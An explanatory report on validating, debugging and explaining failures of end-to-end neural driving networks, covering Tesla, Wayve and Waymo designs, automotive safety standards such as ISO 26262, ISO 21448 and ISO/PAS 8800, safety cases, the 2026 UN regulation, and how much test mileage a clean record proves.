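# Validating, debugging and explaining crashes of an end-to-end driving network

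## How a network drives from video, and what has to be shown about it

An end-to-end driving network is a single trained neural network that takes in sensor readings, chiefly camera video, and outputs steering and acceleration, or a path for the car to follow. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so engineers do not write them. Tesla has run its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), on such a network for several years, and the British company Wayve develops one for other carmakers.

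Most earlier self-driving cars were built from separate parts, and an engineer could inspect the data passed between them. A single network has fewer places to do this, or none. This matters to anyone who has to approve the car, correct its behaviour or explain a crash.

### From sensor to motion

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides a modular system into five stages. Sensors record the surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a lorry 80 metres ahead in the car's own lane. Prediction software estimates where these objects will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path, and a controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it. When the car misbehaves, an engineer can check the records stage by stage until they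 find values that don't make sense.

The chain has its own weaknesses. A detector typically passes on a box and a label for each object, as Kapse points out, and drops the rest of the scene, some of which the planner could have used. Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If the perception stage misreads a traffic light, the car will still drive into the junction even if every later stage works perfectly.

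An end-to-end network needs no list in the middle. In 1989, a network called ALVINN already worked this way. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser image, passed them through 29 intermediate units and produced the curvature of the turn the vehicle should make. The scale has grown since then. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), put the input at about two billion tokens (small pieces of input, such as patches of an image) for 30 seconds of driving, and the output at roughly two, the next steering and the next acceleration. captaincaptain's notes on the talk's slides, *A Peek into Tesla s Autonomous Future*, give the calculation behind the input figure: seven cameras, 36 frames a second, 5 megapixels a frame, 30 seconds, and patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

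7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.5 billion

The route, the motion readings and the sound probably add little to the total, so "two billion" is rounded up generously. When Elluswamy repeated these figures in June 2026, he called them an illustration, not the exact configuration.

The network has also grown, from about 1 billion weights in the previous version to about 10 billion in FSD v15, which Tesla began to release in November 2026. These are Elluswamy's figures, as given in 网通社's Chinese news report *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). But the principle does not depend on size. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an open, camera-only network with 68 million weights that trains in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

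### How engineers train it

Training starts with imitation. Engineers collect recorded drives, each of which pairs what the sensors picked up with what the human driver did. In its simplest form, the training procedure then looks for the weights *w* that make the following sum small:

L(*w*) = Σₜ ‖ π_w(oₜ) − aₜ ‖²

Here oₜ is the sensor input up to moment *t*, aₜ is the driver's action at that moment, and π_w(oₜ) is the network's output. For each moment, the procedure measures the gap between output and action and shifts the weights slightly to narrow it. The sum contains no term for lanes, pedestrians or danger, so these affect the weights only so far as they help to predict what drivers did.

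The choice of recordings therefore matters a great deal. Tesla's fleet produces some 500 years of driving every day, according to the slide notes, and most of it is routine. Elluswamy described triggers and small special-purpose networks that pick out rare scenes, along with a running comparison between the main network's predictions and what happened.

Imitation has some well-known defects. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), begins with ambiguity. At a junction the same picture can call for a left or right turn, so the network also needs the intended route as an input. Drift is a harder problem. Competent drivers seldom wander towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back from there. A network that makes a small error enters scenes that its training barely covered, where it makes a larger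 one, and the errors compound. KE:SAI lists another defect, the "copycat problem". Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network can match the recordings well by continuing the car's recent motion, regardless of the road.

For these reasons developers add a second stage, in which the network drives in simulation and its own actions change what happens next. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which rewards some outcomes, such as progress along the route, penalises others, such as collisions, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, trains its system this way, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Elluswamy proposed the same use for Tesla's learned simulator, a second network that generates the video the cars' cameras would record. Guan and colleagues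 conclude that reinforcement learning works best as a supplement to imitation, to teach the network to recover from its own errors and interact with other traffic. Reinforcement learning also brings back some hand-written judgement, because developers have to decide what earns a reward and how much.

### Why Tesla gave up its modules

Tesla used to build modular software, which Elluswamy conceded in 2025 was "so much easier to debug". The company dropped it mainly because engineers could not write down what people want from a driver. Even braking for an obstacle involves taste, because braking too early is slow, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the right moment differs between a car park and a motorway.

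The talk's best example is a Tesla on a two-way road with a large puddle covering its lane. It can drive through the water or go round it by entering the oncoming lane. A planner that scores its options explicitly would need a penalty for each. The penalty for entering the oncoming lane has to be close to prohibitive, since doing so is usually a terrible idea. But here the road ahead is visible for a long way and nobody is coming, so a human driver would go round without much thought. To get the same result from the planner, an engineer would have to make the penalty depend on visibility, then on speed, then presumably on the depth of the water, and the formula would still get some cases wrong. A network trained on people who drive round puddles learns the trade-off without anyone specifying it. Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems" in a post that the news site Teslarati quoted.

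Elluswamy also had engineering reasons for using a single network. The interface between perception and planning loses information, above all about how uncertain a detection is. A single network also does the same amount of computing every time, so its reaction time is predictable, while branching software can take longer when the car needs to react quickly.

This is a good argument for the design but weak evidence of safety. Tesla chose the puddle clip, and it does not show how often the same network enters the oncoming lane when it should not. If the network made that mistake, engineers would also have no explicit penalty for entering the oncoming lane that they could look up and correct.

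### Pure networks and hybrids

Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many systems described that way keep structured intermediate representations. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, prefers to use the term for a way of training. In that sense, a system with several modules can still be end-to-end if the error signal from the final driving action passes back through all of them and adjusts them together.

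A pure video-to-control network does not have to produce anything a person can read between the pixels and the steering. A hybrid produces intermediate outputs, such as a list of objects, that later parts of the system or a separate check use.

Tesla describes its system as purely end-to-end. Its network can also output objects, traffic lights or a sentence of explanation, but these are auxiliary, and Elluswamy says only the control actions matter in the car. Wayve also describes a single network from sensors to motion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that attempts to join a rule-based system to a learned one often "get the worst of both worlds". However, Understanding AI noticed that Wayve's diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system", about which the company has published little.

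Waymo's system is the clearest hybrid. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A second, which grew out of Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. A third predicts other traffic and generates the car's path, which a separate layer then checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end designs as prone to "black box failures", and its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, made a similar case against rivals' single networks in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But even a correct object list doesn't account for everything that reached the third part, because the parts also exchange embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers that nobody can read directly.

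NVIDIA supplies carmakers with two systems side by side, an end-to-end one and a safety-certified perception and planning one. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA the former does the core driving and the latter acts as a guardrail, as NVIDIA describes it. Bosch keeps blocks for perception, fusion and planning and trains them together. When somebody in the audience at a Vienna conference asked how readable the interfaces between those blocks were, Bosch's technology chief had no clear answer, according to Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*

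Nearly all of this comes from what companies say about themselves, and they have products to sell. Understanding AI suggests that the real differences may be smaller than either camp admits, which seems plausible.

### An unneeded stop

In a hypothetical example, a car travelling on a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), in daylight and with nothing in front of it, brakes to a standstill in a live lane. The traffic behind has a few seconds to react.

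Suppose first that the car has a modular system whose planner contains this rule, written here for illustration:

```
 1  def plan(car, objects_ahead, lane):
 2      for obj in objects_ahead:
 3          if obj.lane != lane:
 4              continue
 5          if obj.confidence < 0.60:
 6              continue
 7          closing = car.speed - obj.speed
 8          if closing > 0 and obj.distance / closing < 4.0:
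 9              return stop_behind(obj)
10      return keep_speed(car)
```

The rule skips objects in other lanes and objects the detector is less than 60% confident about. The car stops behind any remaining object it would reach in under four seconds. The log of the drive lists a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead, detected with 64% confidence. At a closing speed of 30 metres a second, the car would have reached it in 3.3 seconds, so line 9 ran. The camera footage shows the shadow of a bridge and no lorry.

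An engineer can trace the stop to line 5, where raising the threshold to 0.70 would have prevented it. That change would also make the car disregard every real lorry that the detector rates between 0.60 and 0.70, and the engineer can search old logs to find out how many there were. Why the detector mistook a shadow for a lorry remains unexplained, because the detector is now usually a neural network itself.

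The counterpart in an end-to-end system is one line:

```
steering, acceleration = network(video, speed, route, weights)
```

An engineer can save the inputs, run this line again and record every number in the calculation, but none of those numbers is labelled. Training may have produced something that functions as "four seconds" or "confident enough", but it is spread over very many weights that also help the car to stop for school buses and drive round puddles, so there is no threshold to raise. The log has no entry for a lorry, and perhaps nothing in the network corresponded to one. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, mentioned shaking tree branches as the kind of false reason to brake that a network might learn from two billion inputs, and a bridge's shadow could be another.

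### Three separate tasks

Validation means establishing whether the car is safe enough. For the unneeded stop, this depends largely on how often such stops happen, on which roads and with what consequences, though the industry's safety standards also require other kinds of evidence. Rare failures make validation hard. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that a car can drive for a year without trouble and then have one failure that ends the programme. Published figures often do not help much. Tesla says that v15 cut critical interventions by drivers 25-fold, but Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, found no starting figure for the claim. Waymo's engineers can also test each part of their system alone, because they know what it is for.

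How much a developer has to show also depends on who is in charge of the car. In driver assistance (Level 2), the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains responsible. In driverless operation (Level 4), the system does all the driving within set places and conditions, and nobody on board has to watch. If the car stops unnecessarily, an alert driver can press the accelerator to cut the stop short, but a passenger in the back of a robotaxi cannot. The two settings can share software. 网通社 reports that Tesla's customer cars and its robotaxis both run v15. According to OTPP, a Canadian pension fund, Wayve also plans for both settings, with robotaxi trials from 2026 and supervised "hands-off" cars on sale from 2027.

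Debugging means removing this failure without changing the rest of the driving. Engineers can change a number in the ten-line rule and count the side effects. To change the network, they add training examples or adjust the rewards and then retrain it, which may change every weight. Mauricio Muñoz of the research centre AI Sweden told Yoshida that finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible". Elluswamy is more hopeful, arguing that a large enough network trained on all the data at once avoids the "whack-a-mole" in which one repair breaks something else.

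Engineers want an explanation of why the car stopped, and after a collision so do investigators and courts. Kendall considers it naive to expect to find "a single line of code" behind an outcome in a complex intelligent machine, and would rather study such systems through data. Tesla points to its network's auxiliary outputs, but if the network produces a sentence about a shadow, the shadow may not be what made the car brake.

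Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. Engineers might retrain the network until it drives under the bridge without braking but still not know what caused the stop, so they cannot be sure the car won't brake at the next bridge. A fleet's record might show that unneeded stops are very rare, which would help the company get the car approved but would be of little use to the driver who ran into the back of a car that stopped this way.

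## The view that a single network does not fit the safety standards

The international standard ISO 26262 sets out the car industry's method for showing that software is safe. Engineers list the ways the vehicle could cause harm, write requirements to prevent that harm, divide the requirements among the vehicle's parts and check that each part meets its requirements. Critics of end-to-end driving networks argue that engineers can't complete these steps for such a network, because it has no parts with assigned jobs and nobody has written down what it should do in each situation. If they are right, even a network that drives well lacks the kind of safety evidence the industry relies on for brakes and airbags.

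### Rating the unneeded stop

ISO 26262 was first published in 2011, and the current edition dates from 2018. It covers functional safety, or avoiding harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers start with a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, in which they describe hazardous events and grade them on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these scales from the standard. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

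A table turns the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. Events below ASIL A get the label QM, for "quality management", and need no special safety work under this standard. If no grade is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

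The unneeded stop has severity S3 because a car or lorry that runs into a stationary vehicle at motorway speed can easily kill. Exposure depends on how common the driving situation is. Cars spend much of their time on motorways with traffic behind them, so exposure is E4 however rarely the network brakes for nothing. Controllability depends on who is in the car.

| Who is in charge | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Rating |
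|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on board (driverless) | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| A driver who can normally cut the stop short | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| A driver who can easily cut the stop short | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |

All three cars could use the same network with the same weights. The rating drops from D to B only because of the person behind the wheel, and the lower rating is sound only if that person is paying attention. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, pointed out that drivers become complacent when they think the automation is smarter than it is, and that long use of it can erode their skill. This can lead to harm without any malfunction, and the standard's definition of a hazard does not cover such cases. A network that rarely needs help may therefore make its driver less attentive, which would undermine the basis for the lower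 rating.

It isn't clear that the controllability scale applies to a driverless car. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), notes that the standard defines controllability by the driver's timely reactions. The researchers, several of whom work at the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics, would add a grade for how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup function that brings it to a safe state in time. This makes sense for a failed camera. It helps less with the unneeded stop, because nothing has failed that would trigger the backup, and some backups can only stop the vehicle in its lane, which is the hazard in question.

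### From a safety goal to a line of code

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, which inherits its ASIL. Here the goal might be "the car shall not brake to a standstill in a live lane unless traffic, an obstacle or a signal requires it". Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe the next steps in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Engineers refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements on particular hardware and software. At every stage they verify the new design against the previous stage's specification. Once the software exists, they test it in the opposite order, from the smallest units up to the complete system. The safety case collects the results so that an assessor can trace any piece of software back to the hazards it could contribute to.

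The ten-line planning rule from the example fits this scheme well. One requirement would limit how often the detector may report a lorry that isn't there. Another would have the planner stop only for objects in its own lane that the car would reach in under four seconds. A tester can give the planner an invented list with one object 3.9 seconds away, then a list with one object 4.1 seconds away, and check that it stops only for the first. The detector is harder to test, but it has a stated function and an output that a tester can compare with what was actually there.

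With an end-to-end driving network, engineers can still describe the hazard, rate it ASIL D and write the safety goal. But they cannot divide that goal into requirements for separate parts, because the network is a single part. They can only test the goal itself, by driving the car or simulating it and watching for unnecessary stops.

Salay and Czarnecki sum up ISO 26262's approach to rare failures as a "safety assurance principle", by which software developed with enough rigour leaves an acceptably small risk. The standard does not require a measured error rate. A failure that happens once in many millions of kilometres is very hard to observe, so assessors rely on specifications, reviews and tests of small units. If a developer cannot supply these, assessors need another source of equal confidence, and it is not obvious what that could be.

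### Training data as a substitute for a specification

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki were the first to state this objection in full, in 2017. They searched ISO 26262 for assumptions that conflict with machine learning. One is that engineers have completely specified what each component should do, whereas a developer who trains a network has a set of examples instead. The examples are necessarily incomplete, may not represent what the car will meet, and tend to include few dangerous cases because those are rare.

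A specification such as "Stop for any stationary object in your lane" covers an unlimited number of situations, including ones that nobody has recorded, whereas a million clips of cars stopping for objects cover only those clips. Developers hope that the network has generalised correctly from the clips, but a low training error does not verify this, because the training procedure was built to produce agreement with the examples.

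Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, but they did not conclude that carmakers should do without machine learning. People learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples, so software may have to as well. The researchers suggested relaxing the demand for a full specification and using partial ones where possible. For example, if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, software can reject any taller detection.

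Tesla dropped its modules for much the same reason, as the puddle example showed. But when nobody can specify a behaviour, an assessor has no written rule against which to check what the network learned. The more of this behaviour a developer leaves to learning, the more the missing rules matter.

### A structure that does not stay put

The 2017 paper's other main objection is that an end-to-end driving network lacks the kind of architecture ISO 26262 assumes. The standard treats software as a hierarchy of components, partly so that human assessors can understand a complex system one piece at a time. The network consists of connected layers, but these are general-purpose and carry out whatever computation the training produces. They do not correspond to jobs such as finding lanes.

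Researchers might still find functions inside the trained network, such as one group of units that responds to stationary lorries and another that follows lane markings. They could then write requirements for each group and test it. But according to Salay and colleagues, retraining on a slightly different training set can change this structure arbitrarily, so researchers might have to repeat the search for each new version. Even the same training set can give a different network, because training settles on one of many possible solutions. Engineers therefore cannot easily reuse parts of an old safety assessment for a new version, whether or not it drives differently.

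They recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use, and should allow machine learning only inside individual components. They added that a component can be so large and complex that the same difficulties return. This would apply to some hybrids. For example, the parts of Waymo's system exchange embeddings that people cannot read, so dividing the system up helps an assessor less than it would with ordinary software.

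Salay and colleagues based their point about instability on how training works and ran no experiment to measure it. They also cited a result that end-to-end learning can, in some cases, need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. Fleets as large as Tesla's probably make this less of a problem for ordinary scenes, but not for rare ones. The missing specification and the missing units are as much of a problem for today's networks as they were in 2017.

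### Counting the techniques that still work

Salay and colleagues also tried to quantify the mismatch. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 75 development techniques and recommends each more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. Of these, 34 apply to individual units and 41 to the architecture. Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 unit-level techniques by whether a developer could use them on a trained model.

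Techniques that treat the software as a closed box carry over unchanged. For example, a tester can try extreme input values on a neural network as on any other program. Testers can also inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together line by line. About 40% of the 34 techniques do not apply at all. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over directly belong to the lower ASILs, where they matter less.

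This count overstates how well the techniques suit end-to-end driving, because it assumed that machine learning was used only inside the units and that ordinary code connected them. Much of what the 41 architectural techniques apply to is also missing from a single network.

The 2018 follow-up split the list more finely, into 83 methods, and asked a more precise question: how much verification and testing survives if the software has no specification, or if nobody can read it? For each level *a* the score was

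S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

where *m* runs over the methods, C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if not, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the software | 50% | 52% |
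| A specification, but people cannot read the software | 26% | 97% |

An end-to-end driving network usually lacks a specification and can't be read by people, a combination the two researchers did not score. Their figures still give an upper limit, because a method that needs either a specification or a readable network is unusable without it. By weight, at most about 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable, and the true shares may well be lower.

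These percentages measure how well the standard's list suits neural networks, not how dangerous the networks are. For example, one technique that does not carry over is a ban on using the same variable name for more than one thing. The ban makes code easier for people to read, but a network has no variable names and is no less safe without it. Salay and colleagues admitted that the list favours languages such as C and Java, and would also cause trouble for other well-established styles of programming. They proposed that the standard should state the purpose of each technique and let developers find another way to achieve it.

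A developer might respond that Part 6 was never meant for trained weights. Nolte and Salem (2025) write that one of the main challenges for developers of automated vehicles is giving convincing reasons why a standard does not apply. They also warn that contradictory definitions of "AI-based system", and even of "safety", can put companies in tightly regulated markets at a disadvantage.

### When nothing has broken

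During the unneeded stop, the cameras and the computer worked, and the network produced the output that its weights determine, so it is hard to call the stop a malfunction. ISO 21448:2022, "Safety of the intended functionality", deals with such cases. It covers foreseeable misuse and also functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a system can do that lead to danger although nothing has broken. An insufficiency does harm only when a triggering condition occurs. In the example, the insufficiency would be the network's tendency to brake for certain dark shapes, and the triggering condition would be a bridge's shadow.

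The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. The aim is to shrink the two unsafe groups. Before the first incident, the shadow of that bridge was an unknown unsafe scenario. It became a known unsafe scenario once engineers had the recording, and after a repair and a successful test they can count it as known and safe. Nobody can list the unknown unsafe scenarios, so developers can only search for more of them and argue that few remain.

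If both severity and controllability are above zero, the developer must evaluate the remaining risk. ISO 21448 allows different principles for this, such as requiring that the system be at least as good overall as what it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh the new risks. The developer then turns the chosen principle into measurable targets for each class of scenario. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres.

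They also show why a supervising driver doesn't remove the need for safety evidence. In their hypothetical example, a car has a hands-off feature meant only for motorways. On a similar road nearby, the car wrongly concludes that it is on the motorway and offers the feature to the driver, who accepts. They grade the event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which adds up to six and gives QM. Their stated reason is that the driver is responsible for activating the feature in the right place. Under ISO 21448, the same S2 and C2 call for an evaluation of the remaining risk, which they assume turns out too high. It follows that a maker of driver assistance would have to produce evidence about unneeded stops even if an attentive driver had brought the hazard down to QM.

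ISO 21448 suits an end-to-end driving network better than ISO 26262 does, because it works mainly with scenarios for the whole vehicle. Salay and Czarnecki noted that the draft of ISO 21448 had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The triggering condition is hard to identify, because the log has no entry for a false lorry that would point to the shadow. Engineers might suspect the shadow, the low sun or the change in the road surface, and if they test the wrong one, the real trigger could remain in the unknown group.

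### Standards that leave the design open

Those who disagree reply that newer documents do not tell developers how to build the system. The clearest example is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which Shinde and colleagues call non-prescriptive. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that breaks down the claim that the system is acceptably safe into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), the argument has to cover infrastructure and processes as well as the vehicle, and UL 4600 fills a gap that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave for systems at Level 3 and above, where the human no longer has to watch the road all the time. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, has a similar purpose for Levels 3 and 4.

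ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full ISO standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors or "output insufficiencies" in AI elements (ISO, 2024), and a trained model of any size counts as an AI element.

Its main change is to bring the training data into the safety work. Developers have to write requirements for their datasets, analyse the datasets for gaps, and link each safety requirement on the AI to the data requirements that support it. They must also monitor the system in use and re-approve any modified version before release. Seven years earlier, Salay and colleagues had asked for specifications and coverage measures for training sets, so the change meets part of their objection. However, the document does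 not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

Abbaspour and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the same feature, which should run only on motorways. Their requirements include that the software must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a permitted road, that it must update a confidence score at least five times a second, and that the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the score falls below 0.80. These are good requirements because a tester can check them. But they depend on a component that is dedicated to making that judgement and outputs a score for it. A single network would have such a score only as an auxiliary output, and its driving might not depend on that output. So although ISO/PAS 8800 permits any architecture, the practice it encourages is easier with modules.

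*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the University of Warwick with one member from Wayve, divides the problem another way, by splitting up the development work and leaving the network whole. Its safety case has three phases (writing requirements, verification and validation, and monitoring after release), which contain 15 stages in total, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, the developer makes claims under six headings: people, tools, methods, materials (including datasets and test results), organisation, and the measurements that check the other five. That makes 90 groups of claims, none of which requires the developer to find a part of the network that does a specific job, such as detecting lorries.

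The scheme also requires developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer them or openly accept them as remaining risk. This improves on a safety case that collects only supporting evidence. The scheme is weak near the top of the argument, where it replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, supported by a claim that those requirements are complete and correct. For driving, that supporting claim is very broad, and it brings back the problem of the missing specification that Salay and colleagues raised. Chen and colleagues accept that a developer can hardly justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because validated standards for it do not yet exist.

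### The safety case for SimLingo

A safety case written in 2026 gives some idea of what this freedom produces. SimLingo is a research system that takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and puts out driving actions along with a spoken-style commentary in text. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built an argument for it, with a method they also intend for similar systems. ("VLA" stands for vision-language-action.)

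The researchers began with a hazard analysis in the style of ISO 26262. It lists five functions, including processing the camera's information properly, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. It also lists nine driving situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. For each situation, they asked what a dangerous instruction could lead to. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. They then added "safe events", in which the car should obey, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

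The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Claims about its functions support this one. The two that Yu and colleagues develop in detail are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. They divide each of these further by driving situation. The argument never refers to a planner or a detector, so it shows that someone can write an orderly safety case for this kind of network without examining its internals.

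The claims, including "safe to use", apply only to CARLA, the widely used driving simulator in which SimLingo drives. Other cars and pedestrians there behave randomly, and the car's only sensor is a camera. Part of the reason Yu and colleagues give for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect penalty points in the simulator.

The evidence for the lowest-level claims is even weaker. The published procedure gathers SimLingo's existing documents and outputs, breaks the claims down as far as they will go, and then searches that same collection for a "suitable solution" for each lowest-level claim. It does not require new tests, set a maximum acceptable failure rate, or bring in evidence from anyone independent of the system. If SimLingo's developers never measured how often it obeys a dangerous instruction at an intersection, the procedure cannot supply that figure,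 though it could show that the figure is missing.

The safety case would also not adequately cover an unneeded stop. Stopping is one of the nine situations, but the detailed argument concerns stops that a passenger requests. A car that brakes for a shadow without being told to stop would fall under the broad claim about processing camera information, which Yu and colleagues do not develop in the same way. They present the work as a first step and plan to extend it to conflicting sensor information and uncertainty, so it would be unfair to judge it as an application for approval. It shows only that a safety case for an end-to-end driving network can be structured under documents that leave the architecture open. Such a case can have a complete outline but too little evidence to persuade anyone to let the car onto a motorway.

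### The UN regulation

Regulators have now chosen the safety case as the basis for approving automated vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation with matching technical content. The two differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article by lawyers at Covington. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to make it law.

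The Regulation, numbered 185, is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. That would require at least 13 of the 62 parties counted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, which is unlikely because the countries that took part in the June vote agreed unanimously.

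Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They need a safety management system for organising their safety work, and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which the authority audits. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. After approval, manufacturers must monitor the vehicles in service and report serious events. In March 2026 Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These requirements apply from Level 3 upwards. Driver assistance, including Tesla's supervised system in customers' cars, comes under other rules.

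The regulation does not rule out an end-to-end driving network. Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick engineer who worked on the framework with Wayve, called it "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A proposed text for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to define the competent and careful driver, as long as they explain their choice, and would not presume that any one approach is better. This would leave a good deal to the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case. The British delegation has also found requirements in the text that have no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement.

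The neutrality may change. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group look at end-to-end systems separately. According to a summary of the proposal by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan accepts that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the system decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to settle which issues are real, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

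In the same month, the Netherlands suggested instead that authorities audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, without special tests for AI products or a new approval for every model update. This would suit a developer who retrains often, but Salay and colleagues had argued that an old assessment may not apply to a retrained network. If they are right, an authority that skips the new approval would be relying on the company to notice when something important has changed. The drafting group planned to open its next phase in The Hague in December 2026.

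## The view that a network can be judged by its measured driving

Some developers and regulators want to judge an end-to-end driving network by its behaviour, much as states license human drivers. They think safety standards exist to keep cars from hurting people, so what matters is how often a car causes harm, whatever is inside it. A driving examiner likewise watches a candidate drive for most of an hour without examining how the candidate's brain works.

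People who hold this view regard written requirements and tests of separate parts as only indirect evidence of safety. A company can follow ISO 26262 closely and still sell a car that brakes for shadows. A network that nobody can interpret might crash less often than people do, and a regulator who kept it off the road because it lacked a specification would then be allowing avoidable deaths. The industry already accepts part of this argument, since ISO 21448 lets developers set a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and measure against it.

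A network needs a much longer road test than a person does. An hour is enough for a person because the examiner already knows a great deal about people, such as that they want to avoid a crash and that someone who stops for a white lorry today will stop for a blue one tomorrow. The examiner can't assume this about a network. A fault in a network is also present in every car that runs the same version, not just in one driver. For this reason, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, argues that investigators should treat crashes of such cars more like aviation incidents (ETSC, 2026).

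### What a clean record proves

Let λ be the true rate of some event, such as a fatal crash, per kilometre. Assume that events happen independently of one another and that the rate stays the same. Divide a distance *d* into *n* short stretches. The chance of getting through one stretch without an event is 1 − λd/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − λd/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λd) as *n* grows.

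Now look for the highest rate at which a clean record of length *d* would still turn up 5% of the time:

e^(−λd) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ d ≈ 3 ÷ d

If a car covers a distance without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is three divided by that distance, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the car would have had less than a 5% chance of covering the distance without an event. So to show that an event happens less than once in a given distance, a developer must drive three times that distance without seeing it.

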